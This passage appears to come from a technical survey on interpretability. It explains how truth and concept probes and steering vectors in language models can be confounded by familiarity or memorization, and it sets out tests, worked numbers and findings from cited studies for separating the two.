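The most direct test compares novel texts that have the concept with memorized texts that lack it. A probe that follows the concept scores the novel texts higher, and a probe that follows familiarity scores the memorized texts higher. In the plan for 400 texts, this test compares the 30 rewritten permissions set aside for testing with the 30 published refusals.

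For a truth probe, the novel true statements could be little-known facts and the familiar false ones common misconceptions. The model should judge all of them correctly when asked directly, because if the model judges a misconception to be true, a high score for it is not the probe's error.

In the two-factor model, a probe with the direction $2u + bv$ contains more familiarity the larger $b$ is. Its AUC depends heavily on which texts the researcher compares:

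| $b$ | Memorized positive against novel negative | Novel positive against memorized negative | Familiarity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.16 | 2.25 |

The last column compares the effects of familiarity and the concept on the average score:

$$\text{familiarity ratio} = \frac{\text{memorized negative} - \text{novel negative}}{\text{novel positive} - \text{novel negative}}$$

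For $b = 3$ the averages are 9, 0 and 4, so the ratio is 9/4 = 2.25. When the ratio is above 1, the probe ranks the average memorized negative text above the average novel positive text. The ratio is worth reporting alongside the AUC because, as Klein proved, two probes can have the same AUC even when only one of them responds to the unwanted property.

An AUC below 0.5 on the disagreeing texts means familiarity outweighs the concept. Flipping the sign would turn 0.16 into 0.84 and hide the failure. An AUC above 0.5 but well below the AUC on the other two cells means the probe mixes the two properties. With 30 texts in each cell, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a drop of more than about 0.12 is unlikely to be chance.

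### Log-probability within each class

A researcher who can't fill all four cells can still check whether the probe's score rises with a text's log-probability per token under the model, but has to check positive and negative texts separately. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish words, truth and log-probability correlate at 0.95, so even a perfect truth probe would correlate strongly with log-probability across the whole set. Among the true statements alone, a perfect probe would give every statement the same score, and the correlation would disappear.

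In a test set with equal numbers of examples in all four cells, scores from the direction $2u + 3v$ correlate at 0.78 with memorization within each class, while scores from $u$ have zero correlation with it.

The signs of the two correlations also help to separate two different problems. Familiarity may replace truth in the probe, or truth may be easy to read only in familiar text. The average scores might look like this:

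| | Familiar true | Familiar false | Unfamiliar true | Unfamiliar false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity adds to the score | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Truth is clearer in familiar text | 4 | −4 | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, familiarity raises the scores of both true and false statements, so both correlations are positive. In the second row, familiarity raises the scores of true statements and lowers those of false ones, so the correlation is positive among true statements and negative among false ones. The gap between true and false statements is 4 for both familiar and unfamiliar text in the first row, but in the second it shrinks from 8 for familiar text to 2 for unfamiliar text.

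Positive correlations in both classes are evidence against the probe. Opposite signs suggest that the probe follows truth but will be unreliable on unfamiliar text. With 60 texts in a class, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so values between −0.25 and 0.25 could be due to chance.

### New sources and untrained networks

Testing a probe on a new source helps only if the concept and familiarity don't go together in that source. Truth and log-probability also correlate at 0.85 in Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, so a probe that followed probability could transfer from Spanish words to cities and look like a general truth probe.

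A probe that does poorly on a new source is not a general measure of truth, but familiarity may not be the reason it fails. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, so a probe could follow truth in one domain and fail in another. It also cites work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better. Statements can also differ in difficulty. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varies the number of steps needed to decide whether a statement is true.

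A more informative pattern occurs when a probe does better than a controlled alternative on data from its training source but worse on other data. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three small models answer trivia questions and fitted ordinary probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. For the controlled probes, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to detect whether that word was right. Correct and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so nothing about the answer alone, including its length or familiarity, could predict the label.

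On Gemma-2-2b-it, the results were:

| Test questions | Ordinary probe, AUC | Controlled probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the training source | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |

Across the three models, the controlled probe outperformed the ordinary probe in five of the six comparisons on new sources. This suggests that the ordinary probes relied partly on cues specific to the trivia answers, though the experiment doesn't show whether familiarity was one of them. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, which could explain some of the difference.

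The control also doesn't rule out a probe that beats chance without detecting correctness. These probes were small neural networks, which can combine two cues, so they could learn to pair "True" with familiar answers and "False" with unfamiliar ones. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A linear probe can't combine cues this way unless the language model has already done so, and their best linear probe on Gemma reached 0.703 on HaluEval but only 0.558 on PopQA.

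Another check is to fit the truth probe to an untrained network, as with memorization probes. An untrained network has learned no facts, so the probe should perform at chance. If it performs better than that, the wording of the statements predicts their labels, perhaps because "France" appears mostly in true statements. An AUC close to the trained model's is evidence that the trained model's probe doesn't track truth. A probe that passes this check may still track familiarity.

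Shuffling the labels before fitting is an even weaker test of whether a probe follows the concept. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found an average AUC of 0.488 with shuffled labels, which is about chance. A probe that followed familiarity instead of the concept would also score about chance on this test.

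### Separating truth from probable text

In their 2023 work on the LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark added "not" to statements to build datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log-probability is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. Their probes for probable text therefore did worse than chance on these datasets.

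Probes trained on truth in the 13B and 70B models generally transferred well to datasets they had not seen. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved transfer further, mostly on the negated Spanish statements. The two-factor model predicts this improvement, since mixing ordinary and negated statements weakens the link between truth and probability. We would also expect it if the probe only had to learn how the language model handles the word "not".

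The same study provides some of the clearest evidence that another property can be mistaken for truth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate along the same axis whether or not they are negated, but negation reverses the direction, so "Paris is in France" falls on the same side as "Paris is not in France". Marks and Tegmark suggest that such an axis could represent close association, here between a city and its country. In later layers, true statements of both kinds fall on the same side. A probe fitted to ordinary statements at an early layer could be highly accurate and still detect only that Paris and France are closely associated.

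These controls can't separate truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so every true statement was also widely accepted. Telling the two apart would require including familiar misconceptions.

### Truth probes on altered wording

Haller and colleagues make the strongest case that probes can read truth only in familiar text. Their probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but it fell as typos and other changes raised perplexity. They summarized each decline as a standardized slope of AUC against average perplexity, with more negative values meaning a steeper fall. For nonlinear probes on this model, the slopes ranged from −0.43 on the simple statements to −1.76 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Some slopes are below −1, so they aren't correlations, and they are more useful for comparing declines than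 for predicting an AUC.

Models varied widely in how much harder truth became to read. On the simple statements, the slope was −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. On MMLU, it was 0.29 for Gemma, with an uncertainty of the same size, and −5.30 for Llama.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the statements, so their result can't be explained by applying an old probe to unfamiliar wording. It shows that true and false statements became harder to separate in the activations themselves, at least with these probes.

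The paper interprets its results to mean that the model knows the fact but represents its truth clearly only in familiar wording. Another possible explanation is that the original probes relied partly on the familiarity of true sentences. Typos make those sentences less familiar, so they could remove a cue that had been helping the probes.

The third is that the model no longer understands the statement. The changes included up to five character edits, or an extra punctuation mark as often as every five characters. An edit to a city's name can leave the model unable to tell which city is meant, and odd word order can obscure which noun is the subject. When the researchers asked the model whether each statement was correct, its judgments also got worse, with a slope of −0.64 on the simple statements, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe.

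The MMLU questions that the model answered correctly were in their original wording, so its answers show that it knew the facts but not that it understood the altered versions. A better test would use only the altered sentences that the model can correctly restate in ordinary English. If the AUC still fell on those sentences, failure to understand them would be a much less likely explanation.

Perplexity does not fully explain the probe's performance. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation changed neither, but this is weak evidence for a general truth signal because the researchers retrained the probe, and a probe for close association could do just as well on negated statements by reversing its direction. A stricter test is to train a probe on ordinary statements and apply it unchanged to negated ones, as in Marks and Tegmark's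 experiments.

Mishra and colleagues used more natural rewording and found a smaller effect. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair as a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual message. The notes and casual messages had six to seven times the perplexity of the original exam questions. The researchers then applied probes fitted to textbook wording, without retraining, in four models:

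| Change from the training texts | Average loss in AUC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing styles | 0.10 |
| New exam questions, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| New exam questions, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The correct and wrong answers always had the same style, so a general effect of style can't explain how the probe told them apart. The results suggest that a probe can still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when the wording is much less predictable than the training texts. That fits the idea that much of the harm from typos came from obscuring the meaning, although the two studies also used different statements and prompts.

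Still, the new styles removed about a third of the probe's advantage over chance, since its average AUC fell by 0.095 from only 0.775 on textbook wording. The researchers picked the best layer separately for each style using the test results, and other ways of choosing the layer gave losses of 0.08 to 0.16. Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three rewritten ones, so some of the loss came from the narrow training set.

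The probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and style. For Qwen2.5-7B on patient wording, the AUC was 0.880 for rare diseases and 0.748 for common ones. If truth were readable only for familiar subjects, the probes should have done worse on rare diseases. The result is only a rough guide, because a keyword list determined which diseases counted as rare, distinctive names may make those questions easier, and a disease that is rare among patients can be common in medical writing.

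The larger losses on new exams are harder to interpret. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the style of the training exam left the AUC at 0.56, so question format wasn't the cause. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the losses come from how the exam's wrong answers were written. They didn't measure how familiar the models were with each exam, so memorization could also explain the losses.

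### Statements that are neither true nor false

Statements about invented things offer a different test, because they have no truth value and the model can't have learned anything about them. For *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) generated names from common letter sequences, checked that the names didn't exist, and used them in sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". They tested probes on 16 models.

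Some of the probes were trained only to separate true from false. The researchers let these abstain by adding conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labeled texts to decide which labels are plausible for a new statement. A statement counted as "neither" if both labels seemed plausible or if no label did. Even so, the probes often confidently labeled statements about invented things as true or false.

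This is a serious flaw in a lie detector, but it doesn't show that the probes followed familiarity. Conformal prediction guarantees reliable labels only for texts like those used to calibrate it. A probe that followed familiarity alone would put nearly all the invented statements on the false side, so the split between confident "true" and "false" labels is more informative than their total.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that two-way probes produced confident classifications partway through a sentence, at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence contained a claim. This suggests also testing probes on unfinished sentences. If a probe scores "The city of Paris is in" much higher than "The city of Staakess is in", it is responding to the name. The comparison works best with a probe trained at several positions, since one trained only on final tokens may behave unpredictably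 at other positions.

One method adds a third direction for statements that are neither true nor false. But all the examples used to fit that direction contain invented names, so it could just be a signal for unfamiliar names. Statements about fiction can help separate these possibilities, because "Gotham City is in New Jersey" contains a familiar name but is not a fact about the real world.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including false, invented and fictional ones. Then they moved one group to the "true" side, fitted the probe again and counted how many held-out true statements received a different label. As a control, they did the same with random vectors that resembled activations:

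| Subject | Invented names | Fiction | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The counts behind the 8.2% figure, 887 of 9,888, work out to 9.0%, which is still far below 40.6%. Dies and colleagues conclude that the stability of truth representations depends on familiarity.

These percentages measure the effect of changing the training labels. They don't show that reading an unfamiliar statement changes a model's judgment of other statements, or that 40% of the original probe's answers were wrong.

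Group size and distance are two simpler possible explanations for the difference. For word definitions, the 3,500 invented statements outnumbered both the 2,448 fictional ones and the roughly 2,470 true ones, so relabeling them changed most of the "true" class. The numbers were closer for medicines, with 1,000 invented and 804 fictional statements, yet the difference remained. Distance may explain more of it, because relabeling a group near the true statements forces the boundary to shift more than relabeling a distant one. For medicines, the activations of invented statements were 0.44 from those of true statements on the paper's scale, while fiction and random vectors were both at 1.30.

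The original labels also encouraged the probe to use familiarity, because every invented statement was labeled "not true" and detecting unknown names helped the probe classify them. Relabeling those statements as true removed that advantage. Some of the shift could therefore come from the probe relying less on familiarity rather than from an unstable representation of truth. Researchers could test this by fitting a probe only to true and false statements with equally familiar names, then comparing its scores for invented and fictional statements.

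### Projecting out a familiarity direction

If a probe fails because it includes familiarity, a researcher may be able to remove that part without collecting a new contrast set. This requires an estimate of the familiarity direction from separate texts in which the concept doesn't vary. For a permission probe, the texts could be definitions from software licenses, which neither permit nor forbid anything. Half should be definitions the model can recite, and half should be published definitions it can't. The difference between their mean activations, scaled to length 1, is the estimate $\hat v$. Subtracting its component from the probe's direction $w$ gives

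$$w' = w - (w \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

In the two-factor example, $w$ is $2u + 3v$. If the estimate is exact, $w \cdot \hat v$ is 3 and the new direction is $2u$. Unlike the discriminant, this method works even when the original contrast set is completely aliased, because the definitions supply the information that set lacks.

The discriminant also needs far more data than projection, which requires estimating only one direction rather than the variation in every direction. Bhandari and colleagues found that increasing the training set from 20,000 to 1.22 million examples raised the discriminant's AUC by 0.054 on Llama-3.2-3B.

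Projection also removes some of the concept if the two directions overlap. If their cosine is $\rho$, the share of the concept direction's length that survives is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For a cosine of 0.5, this is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 87%. In the two-factor example, the best possible AUC after projection is:

| Cosine between concept and familiarity | Length that survives | AUC for the concept |
|---|---|---|
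| 0 | 100% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 0.67 |

Moderate overlap with familiarity is therefore tolerable, but a concept that nearly coincides with it mostly disappears. This could happen with a probe for common belief, for example.

The method also fails if the concept is unevenly split between the memorized and novel texts used to estimate familiarity. In the worst case, a researcher estimates $\hat v$ from the original contrast set, which gives the same difference of means as the probe, so projection leaves nothing. A smaller imbalance does less damage. If the share of permissions is 20 percentage points higher in the memorized texts than in the novel ones, the result in the example is $1.57u - 0.21v$. Projection has removed about a fifth of the concept, and the probe gives familiar texts slightly lower scores.

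Removing a noisy estimate of the familiarity direction leaves some familiarity in the probe. If $\hat v$ has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction and the error is unrelated to the probe, 36% of the probe's familiarity component remains. Estimating $\hat v$ from more texts helps, but only if they resemble the texts that the probe will score. A direction estimated from famous license clauses may be a poor match for the familiarity direction in single sentences about cities.

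A model may also represent familiarity along several directions. Galeone and colleagues found two nearly perpendicular directions that each separated real names from fake ones, and in Rupa and Andy's experiment a signal removed at one layer returned two layers later. Researchers can project out more than one direction, but each projection may also remove some of the concept. A nonlinear probe fitted afterward could still recover familiarity from patterns that no single direction captures.

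Projection can't help when truth is readable only in familiar text. The gap between true and false statements is smaller in unfamiliar text, and subtracting a direction does not widen it. So the within-class correlations are worth checking before attempting a repair.

After the projection, the researcher should again score disagreeing texts that were not used to fit either direction. In the two-factor example, a successful projection raises the AUC on these texts from 0.16 to 0.92. It also lowers the AUC on the original kind of test set from 0.995 to 0.92, because familiarity no longer helps separate the classes.

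## Testing whether a steering vector moves the concept

Projecting familiarity out of a probe can improve what the probe detects, but that doesn't show what adding the direction to a model's activations will do. Steering needs its own tests because the familiarity component of a vector can change the output by itself, and because a direction that detects a property well may have little effect on that property.

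Suppose a researcher adds the vector from the license pair, $2u + 3v$, while a model writes rules for borrowing tools from a community garden. The concept component should make the rules more permissive. The familiarity component might push the model toward text it can recite, and since the memorized text was a permissive license, the output may shift to license text such as "Permission is hereby granted". Someone rating the rules for permissiveness would rate them highly in either case. Familiarity can also change the output without causing recitation, since steering along known-name directions can make a model refuse questions or invent facts.

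*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested a similar confound, with topic in place of familiarity. It built vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics, then from equally large sets with about 90% of examples from one group of topics. The vectors from the skewed sets had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction and a steering score of 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Using known topic labels to remove the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. Topic made steering look worse because it didn't resemble the concepts, but familiarity could make steering look better, since recited licenses do resemble permission.

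The labels on a contrast set don't reliably show what its vector contains. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) found components related to refusal inside a vector meant to represent unsafe answers.

### The best probe is not the best steering vector

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They varied the constant added to the variance in the Fisher discriminant, which gave a continuous range of directions from the discriminant to the difference of means.

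A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at the same side effect, measured on neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $N$ is a set of 200 sentences from Wikipedia, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token distributions without and with steering. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

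In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when the constant was close to the average variance. The AUC was then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with a constant 10 to 316 times larger, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at the average variance shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

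The results for sentiment were less clear. An intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but the probe used long extracts from reviews while steering used only their openings. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in two of the three models.

Most of the results fit the explanation that only the part of a push along the difference of means changes the behavior. The directions at the average variance had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. If so, a direction with a cosine of 0.3, pushed 1.4 times as hard, would have 42% of the effect of the difference of means.

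In the two-factor example, a few unmemorized positive texts brought the discriminant much closer to the concept than the difference of means. But the difference of means tends to steer best, even though it keeps more of the familiarity, so the contrast set itself has to be balanced.

### Steering memorization itself

If a familiarity component can change the output, steering along it should make a model recite more or less memorized text. Three studies have tried to control memorization this way, though none was designed to test a concept vector.

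Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 famous books. They used no contrast set. In each of 100 runs, they steered with a random sparse-autoencoder latent from one of three layers, at a random positive or negative strength. Strong steering sharply reduced the output's overlap with the real opening lines, regardless of the latent or the sign.

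Steering also made the output worse. Perplexity averaged 1.9 times its normal level, including runs where steering was too weak to stop recitation. On a paraphrasing task, the score for similarity in meaning fell from 59 to between 42 and 50, depending on the layer. Benchmark scores held up well in the latest layer but dropped sharply in the earliest. Steering with one latent associated with cats made the model discuss the phrase "meow" when asked for the opening of *Harry Potter*.

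Suri and colleagues show that steering can reduce memorization, but their results suggest that almost any large disturbance will do the same. A drop in recitation is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents familiarity. A familiarity vector should increase recitation with one sign and reduce it with the other, but these latents reduced it with both.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* used a more specific contrast, between tokens instead of texts. It compared the model's probability for each token with that of a reference model that had seen the text less often. Tokens that were more probable under the first model formed one side. From the activations and gradients on these tokens, the method derives one direction to detect memorization and a separate one to correct it, and it applies the correction only when the detector passes a threshold. The effects were large, and so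 were some of the costs:

| Model and text | Recitation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, pretraining text | 52.9% → 6.9% | Perplexity 21.8 → 28.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pretraining text | 89.3% → 7.0% | Perplexity 19.5 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math answers from fine-tuning | 88.4% → 24.6% | Math accuracy 59% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, invented customer records, three copies each | 77% → 1% | Math accuracy 61% → 22% |

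One of the paper's controls replaced the selected tokens with random ones. In two small models that had recited at least 99% of their memorized sequences, directions computed from the selected tokens cut recitation to zero, while directions computed from random tokens cut it to 21% and 31%. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on finding the memorized tokens. Both kinds of direction were computed from gradients, however, so this control didn't test random vectors.

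The detector was not very specific either. On Pythia-2.8B, it triggered a correction at least once in 97% of memorized sequences and 78% of ordinary ones. Rupa and Andy found that removing a direction that identified memorized text barely affected recitation. Both results are reasons to test whether a vector detects a concept separately from whether it controls it.

The choice of overlap measure also matters. A weak correction on Pythia-2.8B lowered exact recitation from 54% to 25%, but outputs that were close in meaning without being exact rose from 31% to 36%, so counting only exact copies would exaggerate the change.

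### A direction between reasoning and recall

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary difference of means, subtracting the average activation on questions that mainly require recall from the average on questions that mainly require reasoning. GPT-4o sorted the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, into the two groups. The reasoning group also included the math problems of GSM8K and a multilingual version of it, and the recall group also included factual questions from PopQA and Chinese humanities questions.

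Adding the vector on reasoning questions and subtracting it on recall questions raised accuracy in most of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro reasoning questions in Gemma 2 9B, from 29.2% to 44.7%, but many other gains were only one or two points. The researchers tuned the strength on validation questions. In their main results, they compared each steered model with the unsteered model, not with the model steered by random vectors. Steering toward recall raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro recall questions but lowered it on math. They didn't report fluency in the main results.

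One group includes word problems with several numbers and the other includes short factual questions, so the two clearly differ in topic and format. Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the groups across multiple-choice and open questions, English and Chinese, and subjects as different as physics and history. The comparison within MMLU-Pro is the most convincing, since both groups there are multiple-choice. But its reasoning questions may contain more numbers and require more calculation, and a direction that tracks whether a question needs calculation could pass all of these tests.

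A bigger problem for a familiarity test is that neither side consists of text the models had memorized. The study defines memorization as failure to generalize. The reasoning side includes GSM8K, and membership scores could identify GSM8K training problems almost perfectly in the largest OLMo 2 model. A smaller OLMo 2 model was one of the four in this study, so the reasoning side may well be the more familiar one.

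Their best evidence about memorization comes from GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with new numbers and other details. Suppressing the reasoning direction hurt accuracy more on the rewritten problems than on the originals, and slight suppression even improved accuracy on the originals a little. Since the two sets share their topic and format, this suggests that the models partly relied on memory for the originals. Fitting a vector to the difference between original and rewritten problems would have targeted familiarity more directly.

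Another result is weaker than it looks because it covers only questions the model had answered wrong. The researchers collected 184 such questions on which the vector's reading also disagreed with GPT-4o's label, and steering raised accuracy on them from zero to 21%. Any push that changes wrong answers will correct some of them, so this result particularly needs a comparison with random vectors.

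Better accuracy also doesn't show what a vector contains. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) built the same kind of vector for questions about idioms and found that steering in either direction improved accuracy, often slightly more when steering toward memorization.

### A vector that learned the answer label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (August 2026) audited a vector that appeared to correct a logical error. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or contradicts it. If Alice is a friend of Bob, then "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows. If Alice is married to Bob, then "Alice is married to Alice" is a contradiction. Without the vector, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so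 it got nearly all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

The researchers built a vector from the difference between the model's activations on questions it got right and questions it got wrong. This split almost completely matched the split between the two answer labels. When they applied the vector only to the contradiction questions, accuracy rose to 100%, which looks like a complete fix.

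Their test, cross-rule transfer, has four steps:

1. Find logical rules that the model already applies with at least 95% accuracy.
2. Add the vector on every question about those rules.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count the errors that use the label the vector might favor.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, treat the vector as a real repair. If it falls and the errors mostly use that label, treat the vector as a label bias.

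Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model now labeled 298 of 500 entailments "contradiction". The test detects this bias because the old and new questions use the same labels. A standard check for side effects, such as trivia questions, would have missed it because the answers don't use those labels.

Two further experiments support the diagnosis. Steering only at the final label produced the full improvement, while steering only during the model's written reasoning produced none. Raising the score of the preferred label also matched the vector's accuracy on three other reasoning tasks. Random vectors of equal length changed nothing, so a researcher using only that control would have concluded that the vector was specific to logic.

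The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. It states in the text that no strength restored contradictions without damaging entailments, but its table shows 100% accuracy on the full benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse at 1.5, the strength used in the audit. A vector might therefore pass at one strength and fail at another, so the test should cover several.

### Adapting the test to familiarity

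The equivalent test for familiarity fits a vector on memorized text and applies it to novel prompts, where a change in the concept doesn't require any memorized wording. No known study has run this test in full. For permission, it could work as follows:

1. Write 200 new requests that allow permissive or restrictive answers, such as rules for borrowing garden tools. Check that the unsteered model rarely answers with copied text.
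2. Fit the vector under test to its original contrast set.
3. Fit a concept vector to a crossed set, and a familiarity vector to published clauses, memorized against novel, with the same share of permissions on both sides.
4. Draw at least 20 random vectors and scale every vector to the same length.
5. Generate answers with each vector at several strengths and with both signs.
6. Measure permission, verbatim overlap with training text, and perplexity separately.

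What a concept vector represents depends on what is subtracted to make it. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, stored users' preferences as steering vectors and found that a dislike was recalled as a like unless the opposite preference had been subtracted. A permission vector should likewise be made by subtracting refusals, because subtracting neutral text could leave a vector for the general subject of permission.

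Raters who don't know which vector produced an answer should score how strongly it expresses permission, then score it again with any passages copied from training text deleted. If the score drops, those passages accounted for part of the original score.

Verbatim overlap is the share of answers that contain at least 20 consecutive words from the training data, with near-copies counted separately. If the data are private, researchers can instead search a web crawl and the memorized texts in the contrast set. With 200 answers per vector, a rise from 2% to 6% is about two standard errors, so detecting a smaller change requires more prompts.

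Researchers can check whether steering has made the answers less fluent by measuring their perplexity with a separate unsteered model. But low perplexity doesn't prove that an answer is good. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) points out that repetitive loops often have low perplexity, and recited text does too, so researchers should also count repeated phrases.

Researchers should also measure the steered model's perplexity on neutral text, because vectors of equal length can damage the model to different degrees. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), some fitted vectors raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 276 and 401 at the highest strength, while random vectors left it near normal. The comparison is worth repeating at equal $K$, as Sadeghi and Becker did. When they steered models to say "I don't know", random directions raised the rate on uncertain wrong answers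 by 1 to 9 percentage points, compared with 18 to 44 for the fitted direction, so some of a steering effect can come from disturbance alone.

Novel prompts may give the model nothing to recite, so a familiarity vector could have no visible effect on overlap. A second set of prompts therefore uses the openings of memorized prohibitions, such as copyright notices. A permission vector should lower the probability of the exact continuation, and a familiarity vector should raise it. Passages that the model recites only some of the time work best, because their probability can move either way. General damage to the model also lowers this probability, so a drop is evidence of permission only if it exceeds the drop from random vectors at the same $K$.

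### Expected results

The numbers below are hypothetical. They assume that every vector has length 3.6, that effects add up and that no vector does general damage. At this length, the concept vector raises the permission rating by 3 points out of 10. The familiarity vector raises the share of answers with copied text by 20 percentage points, and the copied licenses add 1 point to the average rating. The mixture is $2u + 3v$. Its cosines with $u$ and $v$, 0.55 and 0.83, determine how much of each effect it has.

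| Vector added (hypothetical results) | Permission rating | Rating without copied text | Answers with copied text | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2% | 12 |
| Concept | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2% | 12 |
| Familiarity | 5.0 | 4.0 | 22% | 8 |
| Mixture | 6.5 | 5.7 | 19% | 9 |
| Random | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2% | 12 |

The mixture has more than four fifths of the familiarity vector's effect on copying. When copied text is excluded, it has only a little over half the concept vector's effect on the rating. This isn't visible in the first column, where the mixture does nearly as well as the concept vector and easily beats the random vectors. Its lower perplexity could also be mistaken for better fluency.

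Real results will be messier. A vector that damages the model should raise perplexity and reduce copying whether it is added or subtracted, as the random latents did in Gemma. If the familiarity vector has no effect even on the memorized prohibitions, the test shows only that familiarity did not change the output at that layer and strength, not whether the original vector contains it.

Averages can also hide failures on individual prompts. Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering effects on these behaviors vary widely between prompts and sometimes go in the wrong direction, so researchers should report how many prompts moved in the intended direction as well as the average change. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions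 and when the two sides were well separated. But familiarity can produce both properties, because memorized text on only one side gives every pair a shared difference and pushes the two sides further apart.

The Hubble models would suit this test because their training data includes randomly inserted passages. Adding a familiarity vector fitted to contrast inserted passages with withheld ones should make the model recite other inserted passages more often. The same procedure should have no such effect in a model trained without the insertions. If it does, the vector reflects something other than training on those passages.
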